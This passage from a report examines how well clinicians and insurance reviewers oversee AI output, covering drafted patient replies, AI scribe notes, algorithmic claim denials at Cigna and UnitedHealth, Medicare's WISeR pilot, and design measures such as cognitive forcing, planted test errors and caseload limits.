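Rader and Brownstein (2026) observe in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that physicians adopt AI tools faster than health systems can evaluate them. A hospital that takes a year to assess a chatbot may finish after clinicians have stopped using the version it assessed.

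A hospital cannot carry out most of the human oversight needed beyond the individual patient until it knows that a tool is in use. Suppose an update makes a chatbot give the wrong dose of a children's drug. If the hospital had approved the tool, a clinical safety officer could warn its users, switch it off and look for affected patients. If doctors are using an unapproved chatbot on their own phones, the officer has no list of users or record of their questions. Each patient's chart contains only the doctor's order, so wrong doses in three departments would look like unrelated mistakes by individual doctors.

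## Approving drafts, notes and insurance denials in volume

Software now drafts replies to patients, consultation notes and insurance denials, which clinicians then approve or change. A doctor can approve an AI draft without reading it, usually in a click or two, whereas a nurse who skips a barcode scan has to find a way around the software.

### From composing to error-finding

Suppose a patient who takes the anticoagulant warfarin writes to her doctor that she has felt dizzy for two days. A doctor who answers from scratch has to think about possible causes. Warfarin can cause bleeding, so the doctor would probably ask about black stools or a recent fall. Now suppose software has drafted a reply that advises her to drink more water, stand up slowly and call if the dizziness continues. Everything in the draft is reasonable, so a doctor who reads it for mistakes will find none, even though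 it doesn't ask about bleeding.

Like a missing prompt on a mammogram, an omission gives the reviewer nothing to check. If the draft mentions a drug the patient doesn't take, the doctor can catch the error by checking the patient's medication list. To notice a missing question, the doctor has to work out what a good reply would contain. That is most of the work of writing one, so the draft saves the most time for doctors who don't look for omissions.

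*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, warns that clinicians may scrutinise a note less closely if it reads as though a colleague wrote it. According to *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), clinicians may have to rewrite a weak draft so much that it adds to their work, or they may send it to the patient unedited.

### Replies to patient messages

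Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors find errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians answered 18 simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians caught about a third of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited.

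The simulation was small and no patient was at risk, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual. In real clinics, they often don't use the draft at all. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 American studies, seven of them in working record systems. The three pilots that reported how often staff started from the draft found averages of 12%, 17.5% and 20%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a similar figure, 19.4%, for 75 health workers in New York. The software there drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so many of its drafts were of no use.

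Low use suggests that clinicians don't approve drafts indiscriminately, but they could still miss errors in the ones they keep, which presumably look right. In one of the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. But counting edits doesn't show whether clinicians caught errors, because a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong dose in place. Errors in drafts can be serious. In a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

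*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) compared drafts with the messages that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. They kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. When they kept that much, the final message typically contained 86% of the draft's words. Clinicians therefore tended either to discard a draft or to keep most of it.

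The timings fit the idea that drafts replace writing with reading:

| Median time, in seconds | Blank reply | Draft largely kept |
|---|---|---|
| **From last opening the message to starting the reply** | 34 | 53 |
| **From starting the reply to sending it** | 88 | 74 |
| **Total** | 157 | 153 |

The difference in total time could have been due to chance. Pilot studies in the United States also found no significant reduction in reply time, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Drafts may not save the time a hospital expects unless clinicians start reading them less carefully.

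The Dutch hospital's software made clinicians open a draft as a reply before they could send it, which added a step but did not ensure that they checked the text. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues consider the tool to be outside the EU's Medical Device Regulation because its purpose is administrative and it does not provide decision support. Yet in one of their examples, the draft advised a patient to wait until three weeks after the symptoms of a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample, while the clinician advised four weeks after the virus and mentioned possible further tests. If the regulation does not cover such drafts, patients depend even more on the clinician who sends them.

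### Notes from recorded consultations

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. Errors in a note can last longer than errors in a message, because other clinicians rely on the note at later visits.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI scribe that 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used for 7,545 notes in 2024. The physicians checked 356 of their own draft notes for four kinds of error and rated how much harm each could cause if left uncorrected. In the table, "serious" means the top two of the six harm ratings.

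| Error in the draft | Share of notes | Share with a serious error of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Omitted information** | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| **Invented information** | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| **Real information wrongly included or attributed** | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| **Biased content** | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) had at least one serious error. If that rate held for the whole pilot, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have needed a correction to prevent possible serious harm. The serious errors included a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it and a missing discussion of a CT scan.

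The true rate of omissions may be higher, because physicians could report only the ones they noticed. They typically assessed a note about four hours after the visit, often after seeing other patients. Clinicians can check an invented diagnosis against the chart, but if a note leaves out that a patient mentioned losing weight, they may have only their memory to check it against.

Physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes with usable editing data unchanged. Even a careful reader would leave many notes unchanged, since physicians reported no problems in 68% of the notes they assessed. Draft quality less easily explains why one physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. Some of that gap may reflect different specialties and writing styles, but some physicians may also have read more carefully than others.

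Other evaluations also find that omissions are common. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found omissions in all of them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences by Asgari and colleagues, which found a rate of 1.47% for invented information and 3.45% for omissions. These rates look much lower than those from Davis partly because they are per sentence rather than per note. At 1.47%, a 20-sentence note would contain about 0.3 invented statements on average. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the inventions significant enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

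Some omissions in AI drafts don't matter. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invented passage in an audit of 50 drafts. Six physicians had also written notes on the same cases by hand, and in 21 of 36 instances they had left out the same item as the software. The invented passage described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is too few to establish a detection rate, but the result resembles the mammography finding that inexperienced readers followed wrong suggestions more often.

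*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians in California about why they edit drafts. Several said they restored "pertinent negatives", such as a symptom the patient had denied or a cancer the patient had never had. These help another doctor see which diagnoses the clinician considered and ruled out. The software also turned "possibly" into a definite diagnosis and once recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Clinicians can spot such errors if they remember the conversation, but a colleague who reads the signed note later did not hear it.

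Absurd errors are easier to catch than plausible ones. A Dutch cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* found that its scribe had turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". The scribe also once added advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient mentioned having had cancer. The second error is more dangerous because the advice would look normal in a medical note.

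There is less evidence on how long clinicians spend checking notes. The Dutch clinic estimated that the scribe cut documentation time by about 30% per visit, but this saving combines the typing doctors no longer do with any reading they skip. In an American network of emergency departments, clinicians started 17,780 recordings but signed AI notes from only 13,400, according to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*. Some clinicians may have rejected poor drafts, though a recording can also fail or go unused for other reasons.

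An Ontario government agency assessed 20 AI scribes and found incorrect or incomplete information in the output of every one, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI’s Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada’s Commercialization Opportunity*. The province's auditor general also found that users did not have to confirm that they had checked a note, and recommended that the software require this. The minister responsible for procurement replied that doctors still make the final decisions on prescribing, CP24 (2026) reports. That is true, but a doctor may base those decisions on a note that nobody corrected. A consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) objected that the agency had tested older versions and that newer ones are better. The missing confirmation would matter even with a better scribe, though doctors could tick a mandatory box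 without properly checking the note.

### Cigna's PxDx

Many US states require health insurers to have a company doctor review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna obtained these doctors' signatures through a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Their account relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

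Cigna drew up a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for particular tests and treatments. When a claim arrived, software compared its codes with the list and flagged any mismatch. It put the flagged claims into batches for a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signed the refusals electronically. Former employees said the directors signed without opening the patients' files, and one former doctor said that 50 claims took about ten seconds. The patient then received a doctor-signed letter that described the test as not medically necessary.

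The documents showed more than 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Reviewing those claims for four minutes each, the time for a full check in the earlier staffing example, would have taken about 1,000 eight-hour days.

The system saved money only because review was so cheap. Before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that the change would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price, reviewing the claims would have cost more than refusing them saved.

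Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that the company had a right to refuse. Using it may be reasonable when a test is never useful for a particular condition. But the denial is then based on the list alone, and a doctor's signature wrongly suggests that someone also considered the patient.

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, received such a refusal for a $350 vitamin D test, even though the test had found a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, so appeals would have corrected few errors.

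Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. ProPublica says Cigna repeatedly declined to give further details.

Patients suing Cigna in a federal court in California asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). A request for class status does not establish that Cigna broke the law.

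### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict concerns its forecasts of how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, built the tool, which compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the US government pays to cover people on Medicare.

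The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of an algorithm. The family then paid for almost a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

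The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. The other 9,980 refusals would be untested, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure does not measure the error rate across all refusals.

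The newsletter says federal investigators found a similar figure independently of the lawsuit. Medicare Advantage plans reversed 97% of the appealed refusals that naviHealth had processed. This figure has the same limitation, but it suggests that many of the original reviews were poor, because a careful first reviewer with the same evidence should have agreed with the appeal reviewer more often. However, some patients may have supplied new evidence when they appealed.

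The newsletter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Such a target would weaken review even if employees read every file, because they would have a reason to agree with the forecast whatever they found.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. According to the newsletter's more recent account, UnitedHealth is still fighting the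 case, and Humana faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool.

### Rules on algorithmic refusals

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the decision before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in guidance that a plan may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

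A plan that stopped paying solely because the predicted days had run out would therefore break the rule. So would a plan whose reviewer signed denials without reading them, but this is harder to detect. An auditor who compared the stated reason with the patient's notes might find a denial that made no sense, but would probably pass an unread one that happened to be right. CMS proposed additional safeguards for AI in these plans but did not adopt them in its final rule of April 2025.

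Several states have passed laws of their own:

| Law | Main requirement | If a reviewer signs without reading |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 1120** (since January 2025) | Only a physician or other competent licensed professional may decide that care is medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances | The insurer breaks the law, but a signature can hide it |
| **Texas, SB 815** (since September 2025) | An automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | The insurer probably breaks the law, if regulators can show that the software in effect decided |
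| **Arizona, HB 2175** (since July 2026) | A medical director must review each refusal individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | The insurer clearly breaks the law, but regulators still need proof |

California's law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that a list like PxDx isn't AI. Arizona's wording comes closest to prohibiting nominal review, because it sets requirements for how the director reaches the decision. All three laws would be easier to enforce if regulators could obtain records of which files each reviewer opened and for how long. Cigna's monthly scorecards contained this sort of evidence. No one could plausibly claim to have individually reviewed 121,000 claims in two months, but a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each case would be much harder to challenge.

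State laws also leave large gaps. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage decisions or self-funded employer health plans. SB 1120 would therefore not have protected a patient in Lokken's position, even in California.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely required approval before treatment. That changed in six states on 1 January 2026, when CMS began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. One private company in each state uses AI to review requests for certain services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. Doctors can skip the request, but the company reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays.

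CMS says the AI does not make the final decision against payment. An appropriately licensed clinician must recommend non-payment, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* say clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to AI. There is no published measurement of how often WISeR's reviewers defer to it.

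Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that, over the same period, federal and company officials estimated that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. Both can be true if the software approves the easy requests and leaves the rest to clinicians. But a clinician who knows that the software didn't approve a request may start by assuming that the request is flawed.

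The contractors also have a financial interest in refusals. CMS pays them a share of the savings from denied claims but says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). The penalty could discourage careless signing if CMS rechecked a sample of refusals itself. Appeals alone would be a weak test because few patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed only about 12% of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023, though plans reversed more than 80% of those.

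Use of the targeted services fell in the pilot's first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett, who compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Doctors may also have stopped requesting some treatments to avoid the paperwork, in which case no reviewer refused them.

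In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it began, Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. A House committee voted in June to block the pilot's funding, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026), but a committee vote alone cannot end it.

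CMS ordered Virtix Health, its contractor in Washington State, to submit a correction plan after the company missed the required turnaround times for reviews, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The order was reasonable, because patients had waited weeks or months for pain treatment. Virtix could comply by hiring more clinicians or by having each clinician spend less time on every request. Either would improve turnaround times, so CMS would need to look at the reviews themselves to know which had happened.

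## Measures to make human review effective

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that telling clinicians to be careful is an unreliable way to improve review, and they suggest designing systems to support clinicians' attention. Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, proposed measures for both developers and hospitals, but said that the effectiveness of these measures still needed to be measured. Most trials so far have tested changes to what the clinician sees on the screen. The case for changing workloads or testing reviewers rests mostly on arithmetic and on precedents from other fields.

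### Judgment before output

With cognitive forcing, an endocrinologist grades a nodule before seeing the automated system's flag. This is meant to keep the flag from anchoring the endocrinologist's judgment or narrowing what they look for. The hospital can also compare the saved grade with the final decision to distinguish endocrinologists who agreed with the system from those who deferred to it.

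The best-known test was not clinical. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 American adults who looked at pictures of meals online. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient that contributed most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, made suggestions and explained them. Some designs showed the suggestion at once, while the forcing designs made participants answer first, wait, or ask to see it. On questions where the AI was wrong, participants chose ingredients as follows:

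| Design | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 49% | – |
| **Suggestion shown at once** | 8% | 64% |
| **Cognitive forcing** | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong AI suggestions. But accuracy across all questions was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), so participants using these designs must have made slightly less use of the AI when it was right. Participants who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use it often, did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chooses an interface based on staff preference may therefore choose badly.

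Forcing designs have done poorly in clinical tests. In the heart-sound trial, committing to an answer first did not help participants. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a 373-participant study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

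Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's output does not protect clinicians who then abandon that judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their ratings. When they changed a rating, their reasons were divided fairly evenly among cases where the AI's output revealed something they had overlooked, cases where they trusted the AI more than themselves, and cases where the reason was different or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Requiring a first judgment may prevent anchoring without reducing self-doubt, which would explain the poor clinical results.

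Requiring clinicians to form their own judgment before seeing a tool's advice may also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all when they came afterwards. If that holds generally, this requirement is better suited to tools that are often wrong than to tools that are nearly always right.

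If recording a judgment before seeing the tool's answer added one minute to a four-minute check, a reviewer with 480 minutes a day could fully check 96 cases instead of 120. A hospital that required it for a random tenth of cases would lose only about three checks a day per reviewer and would still learn how often its clinicians switch to the tool's answer.

### Explanations and their format

Explanations are meant to make an automated output easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the output took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Jabbour's highlighted X-rays did little to protect clinicians from biased models, and they left clinicians most of the work of checking. A thyroid tool that put last year's scan beside today's would let the endocrinologist check a claim of growth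 in seconds.

Spitzer and colleagues tested different formats of written explanation on 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, answering in their own words with no time limit. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its errors left in, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

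| Format | Accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Cases GPT-4 got wrong | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis only** | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 5 of 20 | 25% to 31% |
| **Ranked list of five** | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 7 of 20 (first on the list) | 63% to 80% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 4 of 20 | 30% |

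The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated GPT-4's mistakes about as often as those who saw just the diagnosis. They did better overall partly because GPT-4 was right on one more case when it reasoned step by step, and partly because they followed it more often when it was right. On cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although it still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. An explanation that makes good advice more persuasive may be useful to a hospital, but it does not make reviewers better at catching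 errors.

In this study, radiologists adopted a wrong first entry in a ranked list more than twice as often as a wrong single diagnosis. This is surprising because a list ought to remind clinicians of the alternatives, which is one reason to worry about FDA's new tolerance for single recommendations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. The evidence is thin, because each rate comes from four to seven cases and the wrong answers were not all on the same cases across formats.

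Step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. At 240 words a minute, the extra reading takes about half a minute per case, or an hour over 120 cases.

Other research is no more encouraging about explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a dermatology study in which every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice, and concludes that nearly all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

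### An accuracy cue and a traffic light

Software can also warn the clinician that a particular output may be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups and gave them six written cases in a supervised session of about 75 minutes. Physicians could choose whether to open recommendations that ChatGPT-5.1 had produced in advance. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

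The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a rating with a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the rating was the average confidence of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models had 100% confidence.

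Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the nudged group 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. In Qazi's 2025 trial, planted errors had lowered trained physicians' scores by 14.0 points, so the nudge may have reversed about half that drop, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The confidence interval also includes gains too small to matter.

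Both cues appeared together, so the trial cannot show which one worked. The light is probably the stronger cue because it distinguishes between cases. But it is also automated advice, and a physician can accept it as uncritically as a diagnosis. A green light on a wrong recommendation would probably make the error harder to catch.

The planted errors also suited the method because people, not the rating models, had made them. When GPT-5.1 makes a mistake of its own, it is also one of the three raters, and the other two may share its misconception.

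Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a red light was more likely to be right than it would be in a clinic. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. In the trial, eight out of nine red lights would then mark a wrong recommendation. With a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, only one in seven would. That is as poor as the alert in the earlier example, and clinicians might learn to dismiss the light just as quickly. A red light also helps only if the physician has the four minutes needed to look for the error.

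### Referral of uncertain cases

A system can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low, leaving those cases entirely to the clinician. This helps when time is short, because clinicians can focus full checks on the cases where errors are most likely.

For example, a reviewer with 300 cases a day might have time for 94 full checks and catch 60% of the wrong outputs they check. At an error rate of 2%, six of the 300 outputs are wrong, and the reviewer would catch about one by choosing cases at random. If the system referred the 60 cases with the least certain outputs, and these contained four of the six errors, the reviewer could check all 60 and choose another 34 at random. They would then catch two or three errors in the same working day.

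The gain disappears if the system's confidence is as high when it is wrong as when it is right. Referral also marks the remaining 240 cases as safe, and the radiologists in the German screening study spent far less time on images labelled normal. The hospital would have to keep checking some of the confident outputs to find the errors it was missing. Staff also have to judge how far to trust the answers they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment with 455 participants, counted that difficulty as part of the mental burden of using such a system.

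### Fewer alerts, ranked by severity

Hospitals usually respond to alert fatigue by switching off low-value alerts, but a higher acceptance rate afterward does not show that care has improved. If clinicians accept 100 of 1,000 alerts a week and the hospital removes 500 that nobody ever accepted, the rate doubles from 10% to 20% without changing anyone's treatment. Patients benefit only if clinicians respond better to the remaining alerts. Ancker's finding that each additional reminder lowered acceptance suggests that they might. To find out, the hospital has to review charts and count appropriate responses before and after the change.

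Tiering keeps more of the alerts but varies how they appear according to severity. Alerts for the most dangerous drug combinations block the order, middle-tier alerts interrupt the doctor, and the lowest tier appears as a note that the doctor can ignore. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. Prescribers heeded 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the one without. For the most severe interactions, the figures were 100% and 34%. The tiered hospital reached 100% because it blocked those orders and prescribers could not override the block.

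Blocking an order can delay treatment that a patient needs. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to get either an almost unbreakable alert or no alert when they prescribed warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Clinicians gave up the combination in 57% of cases with the alert and about 14% without it, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A hard stop also takes the decision away from the reviewer and gives it to whoever wrote the rule. That may be right for a few combinations that are never justified, but a hospital shouldn't count it as human oversight.

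Redesigning prompts to be less intrusive can also fail. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six prompts meant to bring the treatment of older people with diabetes into line with guidelines. The designers interviewed clinicians, held a workshop, put recommended drugs at the top of the list and avoided interruptions. Guideline adherence rose by about 5.1 percentage points in a pilot at two clinics, but the randomised trial that followed found no effect. Clinicians at the pilot clinics had helped to refine the prompts, so they may have been unusually receptive.

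### Planted errors

A hospital has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it can manage that rate, and ordinary audit is a slow way to measure it. If a tool has a 2% error rate and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors but wrongly changes 3% of the correct outputs, the reviewer accepts about 959 of every 1,000 outputs, eight of which are wrong. An auditor would have to recheck about 120 accepted outputs to come across one missed error. That would take a full working day at four minutes per output, and the auditor might miss the error too.

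Airports address a similar problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. A hospital could do the same by occasionally replacing a correct output with a wrong one and restoring the original as soon as the reviewer has signed. Evans and colleagues showed that inserting test cases is practical in a working clinic by mixing known cancers into a screening service's workload, though they tested how radiologists read images, not how they review software output.

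Planting one error a day in a reviewer's cases gives 50 results in ten working weeks. If the reviewer catches 30, their true detection rate is probably between about 46% and 72%. That range is too wide for ranking colleagues but narrow enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing. Combining the results of ten reviewers would give the department's rate to within about four percentage points. Each test takes the same few minutes as an ordinary case.

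Planting ten errors a day in the tool's outputs would make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. The errors should resemble the tool's real ones, including omissions, or staff will learn to recognize the planted ones. The hospital also needs outputs that specialists have confirmed as correct, so that it can count how often reviewers change a correct output to a wrong one. The test could harm a patient if the software failed to restore an altered output, so someone has to verify each restoration before treatment begins.

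### Caseload limits and protected time

An interface helps only if reviewers have time to use it. In the staffing example, a limit of 120 cases a day per reviewer would mean that 300 cases need two and a half reviewers instead of one.

US federal rules bar anyone from examining more than 100 cervical-smear slides in 24 hours, and a supervisor must set each person's own maximum according to their performance. In 2010, after software began selecting which parts of a slide to examine, FDA advised laboratories on how to count these slides toward the limit. A slide counts as half if the examiner looks only at the selected parts, and as one and a half if it then needs a full examination. Hospitals could count AI-assisted reviews the same way. The laboratory rules show that a limit is workable, though 100 may not be the right number. A department could find its own limit by planting errors in lists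 of different lengths and measuring how many of the errors reviewers catch.

Reviewers need protected time as well as limits on volume, because a reviewer with 120 cases may also be answering the phone. Gaube and colleagues treat the time allocated to reviewing AI outputs as part of how an organisation sets up oversight, alongside clear lines of communication to senior staff. BMJ Future Health (2026) points out that the clinicians whom regulators expect to do this work are already at the limits of their time and attention. Each hour protected for review must therefore come from other work on the rota.

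### Audit and monitoring after deployment

A tool can get worse after a hospital approves it. *Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post-Launch Control* notes that patient populations shift, vendors update models on their own schedules, and clinicians use the tools in new ways. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, use the term "algorithmovigilance" for watching a tool in use, by analogy with how medicines are monitored after they go on sale.

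Individual clinicians are badly placed to notice when an AI is failing. Few participants in the heart-sound trial noticed that theirs was, and *Doctors vs. Algorithms* finds that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Gaube and colleagues suggest that, in addition to the clinical safety officer, a senior radiologist could audit decisions and a compliance officer could demand retraining.

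The override rate is the easiest signal to monitor, but it is poor at revealing small declines in a tool's accuracy. A hospital that pooled 1,000 cases would easily notice a decline like the one early in the heart-sound trial, which a single participant could have put down to chance. But if clinicians are again right 80% of the time unaided and err independently of the tool, doubling its error rate from 2% to 4% would raise the number of disagreements only from 212 to 224. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. If clinicians have stopped checking the tool's output, the override rate won't reveal a decline of any size.

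A hospital with an accurate tool has to compare the tool's outputs with what turned out to be true, using biopsy results, later diagnoses or a specialist's second reading. It should sample both overrides and acceptances, because reviewing only overrides would miss the cases where clinicians wrongly agreed with the tool. It also can't rely on another hospital's results. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a systematic review that found the Epic Sepsis Model's performance varied markedly between hospitals.

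Hospitals have little tested guidance on how to monitor clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 sources on monitoring methods. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The only guideline was of limited help.

| Measure | Strength of the evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
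| **Judgment before output** | Moderate outside medicine; clinical tests mostly negative | Whether it helps when errors are rare, and how much good advice it wastes |
| **Explanations** | Mixed; format affects accuracy, with little sign that reviewers catch more errors | Explanations that are quicker to check than the case itself |
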